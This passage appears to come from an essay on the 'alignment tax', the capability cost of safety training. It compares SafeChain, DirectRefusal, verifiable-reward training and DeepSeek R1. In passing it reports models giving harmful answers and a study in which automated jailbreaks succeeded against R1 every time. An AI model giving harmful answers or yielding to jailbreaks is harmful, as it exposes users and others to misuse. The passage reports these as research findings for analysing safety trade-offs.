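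A conflict between safety and helpfulness in one training setup therefore doesn't prove that every setup has it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that usefulness must fall. Models also have to be equally safe for a comparison of their capability losses to be fair. Canale defines the tax as the capability lost in reaching a fixed safety target. By that standard, the SafeChain and DirectRefusal results aren't comparable, because the SafeChain model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time and the DirectRefusal model 0.8%.

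### Competing with a model trained on verifiable rewards

Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards are stronger rivals to human-feedback models in mathematics and programming. Human-feedback training has a clearer advantage in open-ended writing and advice, which made up most of what OpenAI's customers wanted in 2022.

Olmo 3's results suggest that the two methods also work well together, so a developer might gain nothing by leaving out the preference stage. After rewarding R1 for correct answers, DeepSeek added a stage to align the model with human preferences.

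Sun and colleagues later applied SAVeR² to the full 671-billion-parameter R1, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. This is a small loss in exchange for safety, but it is only part of the total loss from alignment, because R1 had already been through DeepSeek's own preference stage.

R1 also suggests how the adoption argument could still prove correct. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kassianik and Karbasi in which automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded against R1 every time. DeepSeek had used preference training and still released a model that was easy to misuse. That could have been due to technical difficulty or haste as easily as fear of losing performance. But developers have a much stronger commercial reason to train for helpfulness than for restraint, so if competition leads them to cut anything, it will probably be training for restraint.
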